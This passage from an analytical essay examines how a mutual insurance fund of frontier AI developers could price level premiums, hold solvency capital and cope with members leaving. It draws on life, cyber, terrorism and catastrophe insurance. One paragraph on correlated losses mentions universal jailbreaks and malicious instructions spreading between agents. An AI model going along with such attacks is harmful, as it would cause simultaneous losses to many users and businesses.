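| 60% | 256 | 6,872 | 1,613 |
| 100% | 400 | 51,200 | 8,871 |

If costs grow by 100% a year instead of 10%, the third year's cost is a little over three times as high, and the premium is 57 times as high. The last few years account for most of the total, and members know least about those years.

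Suppose the mutual sets premiums assuming that expected costs will grow 40% a year, and they grow 60% instead. In year 3, expected costs are $256 million rather than $196 million. If the typical claim is $50 million, that means about five expected claims instead of about four, a difference that chance could produce in any year. The fund also looks healthy at first, growing until the end of year 5, when it holds $1.78 billion. It then shrinks to $457 million by the end of year 7. In year 8, members pay in another $635 million, but expected claims are $2.68 billion, so the money runs out with two even more expensive years still to cover.

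The members could rescue the fund by raising the premium, but the later they recognised the true growth rate, the more they would have to pay each year. If they recognised it at the end of year 3, they would need about $2.1 billion a year for the rest of the term. If they recognised it at the end of year 5, they would need $2.8 billion a year. Had they known the rate from the beginning, $1.6 billion a year would have been enough.

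Steady growth is a simplification, but the formula works for any pattern of costs. Costs might more plausibly rise steeply while businesses adopt AI and then level off. If they doubled every year until year 4 and grew by 10% a year afterwards, the premium would be $781 million, not far from the original example. If the doubling lasted until year 6, the premium would be $2.07 billion. The members would therefore need to forecast both the current growth rate and when the rapid growth will end. The second is perhaps harder, because they can hardly infer it from three years of noisy data.

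### Why the term must end

A level premium for an unlimited term is possible only if costs grow more slowly than invested money. If costs grow at rate g and money earns interest at rate i, the present value of each year's cost is (1 + g)/(1 + i) times that of the year before.

When g is smaller than i, that factor is below one. The distant years matter less and less, the total is finite, and for a term without end the premium settles at

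P = c₁ × i / (i − g)

where c₁ is the first year's cost. With costs growing by 2% and interest at 4%, members could pay $200 million a year for ever.

In the example, the factor is 1.40/1.04, or about 1.35. Each year's costs are therefore about 35% more in present value than the previous year's, and the total grows without limit as the term lengthens. The premium would be $7.8 billion for a twenty-year term and about $120 billion for a thirty-year term. No constant premium can cover an endless term, because costs eventually outgrow any fund it could build.

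Because each person dies only once, a level premium for life works even though death rates in middle age rise faster than the 3% interest that insurers of Dawson's time commonly assumed. An insurer that sells a $1,000 policy will pay $1,000, and the only uncertainty is when. The risk of death rises every year for those still alive, but fewer of them remain, and the chances of dying in each future year, calculated at purchase, add up to one. The present value of the claim can therefore never exceed $1,000.

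A developer can cause a loss this year, pay for it, and cause a bigger one next year. A mutual could cap what it pays, as a life insurer does, either per year or over a member's whole membership. With a cap of $1 billion a year, the level premium could never exceed $1 billion, however long the term. The cap would make the mutual's costs easier to forecast by leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the least predictable part.

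### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Past losses are little help in estimating the cost of an AI catastrophe, but insurers already estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government created a programme to share the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Hemenway (2026) reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the Senate approved the programme's renewal by unanimous consent on 28 September. Each year the Treasury invents a detailed attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them.

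The Treasury gives insurers a terrorism scenario, and they work out their losses and how they would divide them with the government. In this year's scenario, hijackers blow up a fuel-laden cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while other attackers disable a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury supplies the coordinates, the types of building affected and the time until the cloud service returns, up to 168 hours. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, losses totalled more than $240 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed a similar exercise for AI.

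Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 700 participating companies in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a voluntary exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in 2023. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriters, who are used to having money at stake, would also restrain the more fanciful scenarios. They concede that AI disasters might be much larger than terrorist attacks and might trigger one another, so that a single well-defined scenario would miss much of the damage. They reply that terrorism also seemed impossible to insure in 2001.

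The proposal would cost little and is probably worth trying, but it provides only one of the two estimates the mutual needs to set a level premium. The Treasury asks insurers how much they would lose if the attack took place. Expected cost also depends on how likely the attack is. A $240 billion loss has an expected cost of $24 million a year if its yearly chance is one in 10,000, and $2.4 billion a year if the chance is one in 100.

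*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version in which underwriters also estimate probabilities. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events from the third group to the second, and a separate team of underwriters quantifies the scenarios. The paper calls for the teams to be independent and for the scenarios to cover causes and possible countermeasures in detail.

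The paper starts with a standard insurance model in which catastrophes arrive at random and each causes a random loss. If an average of λ catastrophes occur per year and the average loss is μ, the expected yearly cost is λμ. In the simplest version, λ and μ stay constant, though the paper also covers risks that change over time. A mutual setting a ten-year premium would need a λ and a μ for each year. It could ask underwriters to assess scenarios set in 2030 or 2035, but they would then have to imagine the technology as well as the disaster.

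### The lesson of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will learn to price AI risk precisely, because insurers have failed to do so for computer security. They describe insurers who rely on long questionnaires about a customer's defences, then set the premium mainly by its revenue and industry. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. Checking properly costs insurers money, and customers can go to a competitor who asks fewer questions.

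The record of past attacks was also thin and misleading, because most victims had no duty to report an attack and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as difficult. For instance, when a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, in which case the incident will not appear in AI statistics.

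Trout replies that cyber insurance is profitable, with total claims well below premiums. Revenue and industry evidently track total risk well enough, even if they are crude measures. He also cites nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s had almost no accidents to learn from. They estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

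*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they know they are covering it, even if they know little else about it. The dangers that ruin them are those they never considered, such as the September 11 attacks or the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. On this view, a scenario exercise is useful even when its estimates are poor, because it alerts insurers to the danger. Insurers do charge much more when they know little about a danger. Trout expects cover for new AI catastrophes to cost more than 10% of the policy limit, while cyber cover typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5%.

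The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Schwarcz and Wolff mainly deny that insurance will make AI safer, and they accept that crude prices may keep insurers solvent. Trout mainly defends prices for the market as a whole. If both are right, a mutual could probably charge its members a tolerable price for next year's routine losses, using each member's usage or revenue as a rough guide to its share.

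But cyber insurers survived the ransomware surge because their policies lasted a year and they could raise prices at renewal. A mutual that had promised its members the same premium for ten years would have had to break the promise or run down its fund. The nuclear example is also of limited use, because reactors stay in service for decades and their designs change slowly, so an estimate from the 1970s could remain useful for a long time. An equally good estimate of AI risk made today would describe systems that developers may replace within a year.

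## Why a reserve sized to average costs can fail in a catastrophe

The mutual could run out of money in its second year even if the members forecast every year's expected cost correctly and $635 million a year is exactly the right premium. The expected cost is an average over all possible outcomes, but the mutual has to pay the actual losses, which can exceed that average.

The mutual needs solvency capital, which is money held above its reserve to survive losses worse than expected. The reserve is the money the mutual should have, and the fund balance is the money it does have. A life insurer's fund balance stays close to its reserve, so it needs fairly little solvency capital. A mutual of AI developers might need solvency capital far larger than its reserve.

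### Pooling a few developers

A life insurer with 100,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of dying this year, expects 1,000 deaths. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), which is about 31 deaths, or 3% of the average. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. This insurer would therefore need enough to cover about 81 extra deaths, or 8% of expected claims.

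Suppose the mutual covers five developers, each with a 1% chance each year of causing one large loss of a fixed size. It expects 0.05 losses a year, with a standard deviation of 0.22, more than four times the average. It pays nothing in about 95 years out of 100, and in the others it pays at least one full loss, which is twenty times the yearly average.

For n independent members, each with a chance p of a loss, the general formula is:

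standard deviation / average = √((1 − p) / (np))

The ratio of the standard deviation to the average falls only with the square root of the number of members. If p is 1%, the mutual would need 99 developers just to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the average.

A mutual can also pool across time, using premiums from quiet years to help pay for bad ones, and a level premium depends on this. But five developers provide only 50 developer-years of experience over ten years, while the life insurer gets 100,000 person-years every year. Even if the risk stayed at 1% per developer per year, the standard deviation of the mutual's ten-year total losses would be 1.4 times their average.

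### Losses that arrive together

These figures assume that one developer's loss has nothing to do with another's. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The formula becomes:

standard deviation / average = √((1 − p)/p × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

Even a small correlation between losses makes a large pool's total much less predictable. If the 100,000 lives had a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation would rise from 3% of the average to about 100%, and adding more customers would barely reduce it. For the five developers, a correlation of 0.5 raises the ratio of standard deviation to average from 4.4 to 7.7. At a correlation of 1, the ratio is 9.9, the same as for a developer on its own.

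Frontier developers train similar kinds of models by similar methods, and attackers can try the same trick on all of them. Trout and colleagues report that three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents use. Researchers have demonstrated prompts that defeat the safeguards of many different models (universal jailbreaks) and malicious instructions that spread from one agent to the next. A single court ruling could increase every developer's liability at once. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine were one reason American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s.

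There are reasons to think the correlation is well below 1. According to Trout and colleagues, most companies that build AI applications keep a second supplier's model as a backup, and developers patch newly discovered weaknesses quickly. Attacks that work on every model have so far been demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. But a backup model mainly limits the damage from an outage, and does little for a customer whose agent has already paid the wrong people or published confidential files.

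Leung and colleagues count independence of losses among their conditions for an insurable risk. They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged only one threat to be a new kind of problem for insurers, the reliance of so many businesses on so few underlying models. An ordinary insurer can limit this exposure by declining some customers who use the same model. A mutual of frontier developers insures the companies that make those models, so it cannot avoid the exposure without turning away its own members.

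### One $20 billion event

Suppose instead that all the expected costs in the ten-year example come from a single kind of disaster. Routine claims are zero, but in any year one of the members may cause a loss of $20 billion. The chance of this loss must be 0.5% in year 1 to give an expected cost of $100 million. That chance grows by 40% a year, like the expected cost, and reaches 10.3% in year 10. The yearly expected costs, the premium and the reserve are the same as before.

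Multiplying the yearly chances of avoiding an event (0.995 × 0.993 × 0.990 and so on down to 0.897) gives about a 70% chance of getting through ten years without one, and so about a 30% chance of at least one. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what the mutual would have at the end of each year if no event had happened by then, and what would remain unpaid if one then took place. The next part covers the last column.

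| Year | Chance of the event | Fund balance | Unpaid part of a $20 billion loss | Yearly cost of holding the unpaid part at 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 19.4 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.3 | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 2.7 | 17.3 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 2.7% | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 5.3% | 5.9 | 14.1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.6 | 12.4 | 0.62 |

An event in any year bankrupts the fund. The fund would pay victims about six cents on the dollar if the event happened in year 2 and 38 cents if it happened in year 10. At $635 million a year, the members would need about 21 years without an event to collect $20 billion. If they paid $1.67 billion a year, they could have the full sum by the end of year 10, but the fund would still hold only $3.4 billion if an event happened in year 2.

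The premium is still right on average. There is a 70% chance that no event occurs in the decade and the mutual finishes with an unneeded $7.6 billion. There is a 30% chance of at least one event. If someone lent the mutual whatever it lacked at 4% interest, which nobody has promised to do, it would finish those decades an average of about $17.6 billion in debt. Weighted by their probabilities, the surplus and the debt cancel out, which is all the equivalence principle guarantees.

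Routine losses with the same expected cost would be much easier to manage. If the mutual paid independent claims of $1 million each, about 100 in year 1 and about 2,070 in year 10, its final balance would typically be within about $90 million of zero. With the single $20 billion event, the final balance has a standard deviation of $12.6 billion if it is allowed to go negative.

To stay solvent, the mutual would also need money beyond what it owes the victims. After an event at the end of year 6, it would still owe cover for years 7 to 10, so it should still hold the $2.47 billion reserve. It would need $22.5 billion to pay the loss and continue providing cover, but it would have $4.2 billion, a shortfall of $18.3 billion.

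### What it would cost to close the gap

Outside investors could put up the missing money at the start, and the mutual could return part of it each year as its own balance grew. The money would earn 4% in the fund, but investors would want a higher return because a single catastrophe could wipe out their whole investment. They would want compensation for expected losses, plus a reward for taking the risk. The last column of the table assumes a reward of 5% a year and leaves out the compensation for expected losses. The 5%, like the other figures in the example, is invented.

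Over ten years without an event, the reward alone would cost $8.0 billion, more than the members' premiums of $6.35 billion. The premiums would still be in the fund at the end, with interest, but the $8.0 billion would have been spent. Even a reward of 2% a year would cost $3.2 billion. When losses are rare and very large, much of the price of insurance goes to keeping money available that will probably never be needed.

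If the mutual bought reinsurance, the reinsurer would have to hold the money instead and would charge for doing so. At the prices Trout heard from insurers, 6 to 10% of the policy limit, cover for the missing $19.4 billion would cost $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion in the first year. The expected loss on that cover is $97 million. Trout also thought the market would probably fail at limits much above $500 million, and the mutual would need almost forty times that limit.

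Reinsurers charge more than the expected loss for better-understood disasters too. In *On the Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, Froot and O'Connell studied American catastrophe reinsurance between 1970 and 1994, using records from the broker Guy Carpenter. Prices generally exceeded fair value, especially after large events, and the reinsurers' high cost of capital seemed to be an important reason. The data are old, but the same pattern would hurt the mutual, because it would have to replace its cover just after a disaster, when its fund was empty and cover was most expensive.

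Unlike the mutual, a large reinsurer can use the same capital to back policies against Japanese earthquakes, Florida hurricanes and AI accidents, because they are unlikely to happen in the same year. A mutual that insures only AI has to hold all its capital against one kind of disaster. In principle, reinsurance should be the cheaper way to cover the shortfall, if reinsurers could estimate the risk and did not expect an AI disaster to hurt their other business.

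The mutual could also hold less capital and accept some chance of failure, as every insurer does. But the European one-in-200 standard is awkward to apply to a single large event, because a small error in the estimated probability could change the required solvency capital from zero to billions of dollars. In year 1 the chance of the event is exactly one in 200, so the mutual would meet the standard with no solvency capital. In year 2 the chance is 0.7%, and the mutual would need another $18.7 billion.

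### Jaffee and Russell on holding capital across time

Economists have studied the same difficulty with natural disasters. In *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* (1996; final version in the *Journal of Risk and Insurance*, 1997), Jaffee and Russell asked why American insurers were so reluctant to cover earthquakes and hurricanes. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, 93% of insurers in California either stopped selling home insurance or sharply restricted it.

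The usual explanations for a missing insurance market did not satisfy them. Homeowners rarely know more than their insurer about the next earthquake, for example, and cannot cause one. Jaffee and Russell concluded that the main obstacle was capital. An insurer needs access to an enormous sum from the day it takes on the risk, but premiums arrive in modest yearly amounts. Reimer, in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risk*, a synopsis of the article, explains that they saw the task as using steady yearly premiums to cover "a highly volatile flow of annual loss payments". In their view, nothing about catastrophes themselves prevents this, since the quiet years can pay for the terrible one. Companies were unable or unwilling to keep the money in the meantime, for four reasons:

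- Accounting rules did not let an insurer set up a reserve for a loss that it expected but had not yet suffered.
- The government taxed money kept for a future catastrophe as ordinary profit.
- A company with a large pile of cash attracted takeover bids from buyers who wanted the cash for something else.
- Regulators hesitated to approve higher prices for a company that already looked rich.

A mutual that charged a level premium for AI disasters would be trying to do what Jaffee and Russell said insurers could not do. Some of the obstacles would be lower for a mutual, but none would disappear. If the United States taxed all the mutual's premiums and interest at the corporate rate of 21%, the fund would hold about $5.8 billion after ten years without an event, instead of $7.6 billion. The members could probably deduct their premiums from their own taxable profits if the tax authorities accepted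 the arrangement as insurance, so as a group they might lose little, but the fund would have less money for the victims of an accident.

A mutual has no shares, so nobody can launch a hostile bid for it, but its members own it and could vote to take the money back. After six years without a claim, the mutual would hold $1.7 billion more than its reserve. A developer short of cash would see a fund that had never paid a claim and held more than its own actuaries had asked for. The mutual needs that surplus as the start of its solvency capital, so the members would have to commit in advance not to withdraw it.

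Jaffee and Russell (2005) returned to the subject after Hurricane Katrina in *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?* and were more optimistic. They pointed out that a flood that does $50 billion of damage once a century has an expected cost of $500 million a year, while American property and casualty insurers could together bear losses of about $400 billion. Insurers had at some point covered every kind of American catastrophe, often cheaply, but left the market after a disaster, which Jaffee and Russell saw as something of a panic. They suspected that managers disliked catastrophe insurance because one bad quarter spoils a smooth record of profits, although several studies had found that insurers' share prices held up or even rose after earthquakes.

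This is the best reason to think the $20 billion gap could be closed. The sum is large for five developers but small for the world's insurers and investors. However, the argument depends on insurers being able to charge a price that leaves a reasonable profit, which they have struggled to do even for hurricanes. Jaffee and Russell cite an estimate that Hurricane Andrew in 1992 wiped out about ten years of insurers' earnings in Florida, and that four hurricanes in 2004 wiped out another eleven. Insurers have more than a century of hurricane records, but they could not say with any confidence whether the yearly chance of an AI disaster was 0.5% or 5%.

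### What accounting rules allow today

An equalisation reserve is money that an insurer sets aside in good years to use in bad ones. *Most Efficient Fluctuation Reserves*, an actuarial paper, describes the aim as smoothing out years of large profit and large loss. A catastrophe reserve does the same for losses from disasters. Insurers consider these reserves prudent, but investors may think the company is hiding profits.

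International accounting rules support the investor's view. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 4* prohibited insurers from recording a liability for possible claims under contracts that did not yet exist, and it gave catastrophe and equalisation provisions as examples. *IFRS 17* replaced it in 2023. An insurer must now estimate all the future cash flows within the boundary of its existing contracts, according to *Topic 601*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO. A reserve for contracts the insurer has yet to sign therefore still does not count as a liability.

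Whether the mutual can report its early overpayments as a reserve depends largely on the length of its contracts. If members renewed every year and merely intended to keep paying $635 million, the overpayments would be profit, and the mutual could not report a liability for the expensive years ahead. If they signed a binding ten-year contract, it would cover those years, and the mutual could report a reserve much as a life insurer does. But under IFRS 17, a contract's boundary ends once the insurer can reassess the risk and charge a new price that fully reflects it. Members who cannot forecast the growth of AI risk have good reason to keep the option of repricing, though keeping it may prevent the mutual from reporting the reserve as a liability.

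Even with a ten-year contract, the mutual could record a liability only for expected costs plus some allowance for uncertainty. In the example, that is roughly $2.5 billion after six years. The mutual would need many billions more to survive the event, and that money counts as its own capital. Accounting rules don't forbid it from holding this capital, but in the accounts it looks like the members' wealth.

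American rules also recognise a catastrophe loss only after the catastrophe has happened. *Reserving for Catastrophes*, an actuarial paper from 2002, explains that state insurance regulators had been working since the mid-1990s on a reserve that insurers could build up before a disaster and pay tax on later. PropertyCasualty360's *Unlike Many Countries, U.S. Doesn't Allow Cat Reserves for Future Events* (2011) reported that insurers strongly opposed having to earmark money without a tax deduction. One of their associations had written that earmarking would add no capital and would tie up existing money that might be needed for other claims.

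That objection is fair from a company that also insures cars and houses. It is much weaker for a mutual that pays only one kind of claim, because its fund is meant to trap the money.

Other countries have been more generous. *Catastrophe Risk*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that in 2004 insurers in all six European countries it examined could set up tax-deductible catastrophe reserves. An AI mutual might therefore choose its home partly for the tax treatment. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Deductions for Catastrophic Risk Insurance Reserves* presents the case against such a deduction. Most businesses deduct a loss when it happens, so letting insurers deduct it earlier is a subsidy, which makes economic sense only if there is a market failure. AI development involves such a failure, because a developer that can't pay for all the harm it causes leaves part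 of the cost to others. That could justify the deduction, but only if the money stayed in the fund.

### When the disaster also sinks the investments

So far the fund has earned a steady 4%, whatever happened in the world. A life insurer can come close to a steady return because a customer's death has no effect on the stock market, but a large AI accident might crash the market.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November about how much companies are borrowing to build AI. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. A Hong Kong account of the report, 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026),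 adds that share prices still looked high on some measures after recent falls, and that complex, circular borrowing had made trouble more likely to spread from one area to others.

EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said AI investment could threaten stability if returns disappoint or if public trust in the technology weakens. A $20 billion accident would likely weaken that trust. The Bank did not base its warning on an AI accident, though, and disappointing profits could cause the same damage without one.

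An ordinary share index would give the mutual little protection. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies have produced about three quarters of the returns of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, since ChatGPT launched. If the mutual held shares and they fell by 40% at the time of an event in year 6, it would have $2.5 billion for the victims instead of $4.2 billion. If investors had supplied the missing solvency capital and the mutual had put that into shares too, the same fall would leave it with $12 billion instead of the full $20 billion.

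As a remedy, the mutual could keep its money in short-term government bonds and accept a lower return. If the fund earned 2% instead of 4%, the level premium would rise from $635 million to $666 million, or about 5%. The increase is small because the expected costs fall due, on average, about two and a half years after the premiums that pay for them, so the mutual gives up the extra 2% a year for only about that long.

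Bonds from data-centre builders might pay more, but they would lose value in the same week as the claims arrived. Shares in the members and members' promises to pay later would be poor choices for the same reason. But safe investments would not protect the mutual's future income, because the remaining years' premiums would have to come from developers whose revenue and share prices had just fallen. Calling on members for more money after a loss has the same weakness.

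### A simulated insurance market that stayed solvent

Some evidence from a computer model is more encouraging. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 businesses that could buy AI services from four suppliers and insure themselves against the resulting losses. A language model made the businesses' decisions over 300 simulated days. To generate the losses, an AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as updating records and clearing out files, and a program converted its mistakes into sums of money.

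By the end, the insurers had collected $7.8 million in premiums and paid $4.7 million in claims. An average of 1.3 businesses went bankrupt, compared with 4.3 in the same economy without insurance. Premiums arrived steadily while claims came in bursts, so the pool accumulated money between losses and paid out when businesses were short of cash, as a level-premium fund is supposed to do.

The insurers were never in much danger, though. The four private ones started with $17.5 million of capital, nearly four times all the claims they and a backup insurer went on to pay, so they could have remained solvent without collecting any premiums. Their prices also included a large margin, which is why premiums exceeded claims by two thirds. The AI mutual starts with no capital, and its $635 million contains no margin.

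The simulation also capped each claim payment at the policy limit or the insurer's capital above a set minimum, whichever was lower, and the business bore the rest. Insurers therefore could not go bankrupt by paying claims, however large the losses, but businesses were left with $3.1 million of eligible losses that insurance did not cover. If the AI mutual capped its payments at the money it had, it would also remain solvent after a $20 billion event, but the victims would go without most of their compensation.

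The most important difference is in the losses. Each business had its own accidents, and the most serious type of mistake, destroying files, had a base cost of $12,000 before adjustments for the size of the business and the severity of the error. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a shock that hits many customers of the same AI supplier at once, and they recommend testing one next.

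The published settings imply that the 300 businesses together owned about $255 million of assets, and each private policy covered losses up to a limit of 18 to 33% of the business's assets. If a shared flaw caused every insured business to claim its policy limit, a rough estimate puts total claims at $37 million or more, over twice the private insurers' starting capital.

Yuan and colleagues call their simulation a proof of concept, and it is reasonable evidence that a well-capitalised pool can handle the everyday mistakes of AI agents. It provides little evidence about whether a level premium would work for a rare disaster, even setting aside the size of the losses. The simulated policies lasted at most 270 days, and the insurers raised their prices by 20% or 75% when their capital ran low, which a level premium would not allow.

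## What happens when developers leave, fail or join late

Even a mutual with ample capital needs its members to keep paying. In the example, the $2.47 billion reserve at the end of year 6 covers only about half of the remaining claims, and members' premiums must cover the rest. If a developer stops paying before the term ends, which insurers call a lapse, the cost to the other members depends on how much of its risk stays with the mutual and whether it takes any money out.

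### Why safer developers leave first

Suppose the mutual has four members, each paying a quarter of the premium, and by the end of year 6 they can all see that some are more dangerous than others. Developer A accounts for $120 million of the $753 million expected cost in year 7, B for $160 million, C for $200 million and D for $273 million. The proportions stay the same until year 10.

If the mutual charged only for the coming year and divided the cost equally, each member would pay $188 million. A would pay $68 million more than its own risk costs, so it would do better alone. After it left, the other three would have to share $633 million, or $211 million each. That is more than the expected cost of either B or C, so they would go too, leaving D alone. This is adverse selection, in which a price based on the average drives away members who are safer than average and so raises the average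 cost of those who stay. The American assessment societies lost their younger members in much the same way.

A level premium makes leaving more expensive. After six years, each member still owes $159 million a year for four years, which has a present value of $576 million. Expected claims over those years have a present value of $761 million for A, the safest member, so even A gains $185 million by staying. Its overpayments in the first six years cover the difference, and it would forfeit them by leaving. A member would gain by leaving then only if its expected costs were below 48% of an equal share.

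Members have much less to lose by leaving at first. After year 1 the threshold is 90%, so a developer only a little over 10% safer than average would gain by leaving. If a catastrophe emptied the fund at the end of year 6, members would have no prepaid money left to lose, and the mutual would need about $1.3 billion a year in premiums to cover the remaining expected costs.

These comparisons count only expected costs. A developer that feared a ruinous loss would pay more than its expected cost to share that loss, but a judgment-proof developer might not be willing to pay even that much.

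### Evidence from life insurance

Life insurers have the same problem, since they must keep their promises while their customers can leave at any time. In *The role of commitment in dynamic contracts*, Hendel and Lizzeri (2003) studied policies for which they knew every future premium. All were front-loaded, meaning that customers paid more than the current expected cost in the early years. Contracts with heavier front-loading had lower lapse rates and a lower present value of premiums over the period of cover. Hendel and Lizzeri argue that these contracts keep more of the healthy customers, so the insurer can charge everyone less.

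In an earlier version of their paper, Hendel and Lizzeri (2000) estimated that level premiums protect customers almost completely against reclassification risk, the danger that their health will worsen and their insurer will raise the price. Front-loaded policies lapse less often, which is encouraging for the mutual, but this does not prove that front-loading made customers stay, because people who already intend to keep a policy for decades have good reason to choose a front-loaded one. A mutual that imposed a level premium on every developer would also have to keep developers who do not already intend to stay.

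Gottlieb and Smetters (2016), in *Lapse-Based Insurance*, argue instead that life insurers use front-loading to profit from customers who leave. Almost 25% of customers with permanent policies drop them within three years, and 40% within ten. They examined 56 twenty-year policies on sale in California in 2013, each offering $500,000 of cover to a healthy man of 35. If he dropped the policy between the fifth and tenth years, the insurer would gain between $177 and $1,486 in present value. If he kept it to the end, the insurer would lose between $304 and $2,464. Competition forces insurers to pass the gains on through lower premiums, so the customers who leave subsidise those who stay.

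In a survey of recent customers of one large insurer, only 2.8% said they planned to stop early, although the insurer's past experience suggested that about 60% would. Loss of income is a common reason for stopping. Forgetfulness accounted for 37.8% of lapses in a second survey, reported in the published version (Gottlieb and Smetters, 2021).

A developer could miss a $159 million payment because it ran out of cash, though it is unlikely to forget one. *Poverty Tax* (Mendelson, 2024) summarises research showing that life insurance lapses follow the economic cycle. Developers' lapses might cluster even more, because developers raise money from many of the same investors. If those investors lost enthusiasm for AI, several members could miss their premiums in the same year, including some that intended to stay.

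### When prepayment helps

*Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, March 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes members who might quit from members who might lie. In the model, people with unpredictable incomes share risk through an insurer, paying in after a good year and receiving money after a bad one. Someone who has just had a good year is tempted to keep the money and quit, even though that means going without insurance forever.

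Prepayment reduces the temptation, because the insurer already holds part of the money. Full insurance becomes possible if

u(ȳ) / (1 − β) ≥ u(yₕ − f) + βV

u is the satisfaction a person gets from spending an income, ȳ is average income, yₕ is income in a good year and f is the prepayment. β is the weight a person gives to next year relative to this year, and V is the lifetime value of managing without insurance. The left side is the value of receiving the average income every year for ever, and the right side is the value of quitting after a good year and losing the prepayment. A larger f makes quitting less attractive.

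In Karaivanov's numerical example, income is 2 in a good year and 1 in a bad year. The condition holds once the prepayment reaches about 0.018, less than 1% of a good year's income. But people in that example are almost willing to stay without any prepayment, so the example is a poor guide to how much developers would have to prepay.

Karaivanov proves that prepayment brings no improvement if the insurer cannot see people's incomes, whether or not people can also quit. Someone who has had a good year can report a bad one and collect. Everyone makes the same prepayment before knowing what kind of year it will be, so the prepayment doesn't make lying less profitable. In August, Karaivanov (2026) obtained the same results in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow* after limiting the prepayment to the lowest income a person could have.

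An auditor can check a developer's revenue much more easily than its safety. A developer may know of near misses that would increase its share of the premium. It has paid the same money into the fund whether or not it reports them, so a level premium gives it no reason to disclose them. Karaivanov's model concerns hidden income, but the same reasoning applies to hidden danger, so the mutual would still have to inspect its members.

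### What a departing developer leaves behind

The cost of a departure follows from the forward version of the reserve formula. Let M be the present value of all members' remaining premiums and L the present value of all remaining expected claims. A developer with a share s of both the risk and the premiums leaves without a refund, and a fraction k of its risk stays with the mutual. The mutual's gap is then:

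gap = s × (M − (1 − k) × L)

At the end of year 6, M is $2,305 million and L is $4,777 million. For a developer with a quarter of the risk, the gap in millions of dollars is:

| Part of its risk that stays | Gap with no refund | Gap if it takes its $618 million share of the reserve |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −618 (a gain) | 0 |
| Half | −21 (a gain) | 597 |
| All | 576 | 1,194 |

If the departing developer stops paying but all its risk stays, the other members have to cover another $576 million. With three equal members left, each would pay $212 million a year instead of $159 million. If the developer takes all its risk with it, the others gain $618 million, because they keep its share of the reserve and no longer need that money to cover its risk. If the developer gets no refund, the others lose money when more than about 52% of its risk stays.

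Some risk nearly always remains after a developer leaves. The developer may have published a model's weights, the numbers from training that let anyone with a copy run the model. It cannot recall them, and someone could misuse them years later. It may also have caused harm that nobody has yet noticed or taken to court. If the mutual covers every incident that occurs during membership, it will receive those claims after the developer has gone. It could avoid this by covering only claims made during membership, but some victims' claims would then be uninsured.

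A developer that leaves by choice usually stays in business and becomes responsible for its own future accidents, so much of its risk leaves with it. Under the joint liability scheme that Oxford Law Blogs described, however, the departing developer would pay for its small accidents, but the remaining members could still have to pay for most of a catastrophe.

Bankruptcy ends the premiums at once, and the mutual must claim anything already due alongside other creditors. The developer stops training new models, which removes some future risk, but its creditors may sell the existing ones to a buyer with less interest in safety. Claims over past harm remain, without a solvent developer to share the cost. Similarly, a federal fund has had to pay sick miners' benefits after American coal operators went bankrupt.

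If one member buys another, the merged company can take over both sets of premiums and both sets of risks. The mutual loses no money, though it has one fewer independent payer. A purchase by an outsider is more dangerous because, unless the contract binds the buyer, the buyer could move the engineers and models into its own company and leave the mutual with a member that has old liabilities and no revenue.

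A developer that moves abroad can keep serving the same customers over the internet. It might escape the law that required it to contribute, while nearly all its risk stays in the country it left. Whether the mutual still has to pay depends on how its rules define cover. If it covers only members' liabilities, victims would have to pursue a foreign company themselves. If it protects everyone in the country, this could be the most expensive kind of exit for the mutual, because the developer would keep growing without paying premiums.

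### Joining late

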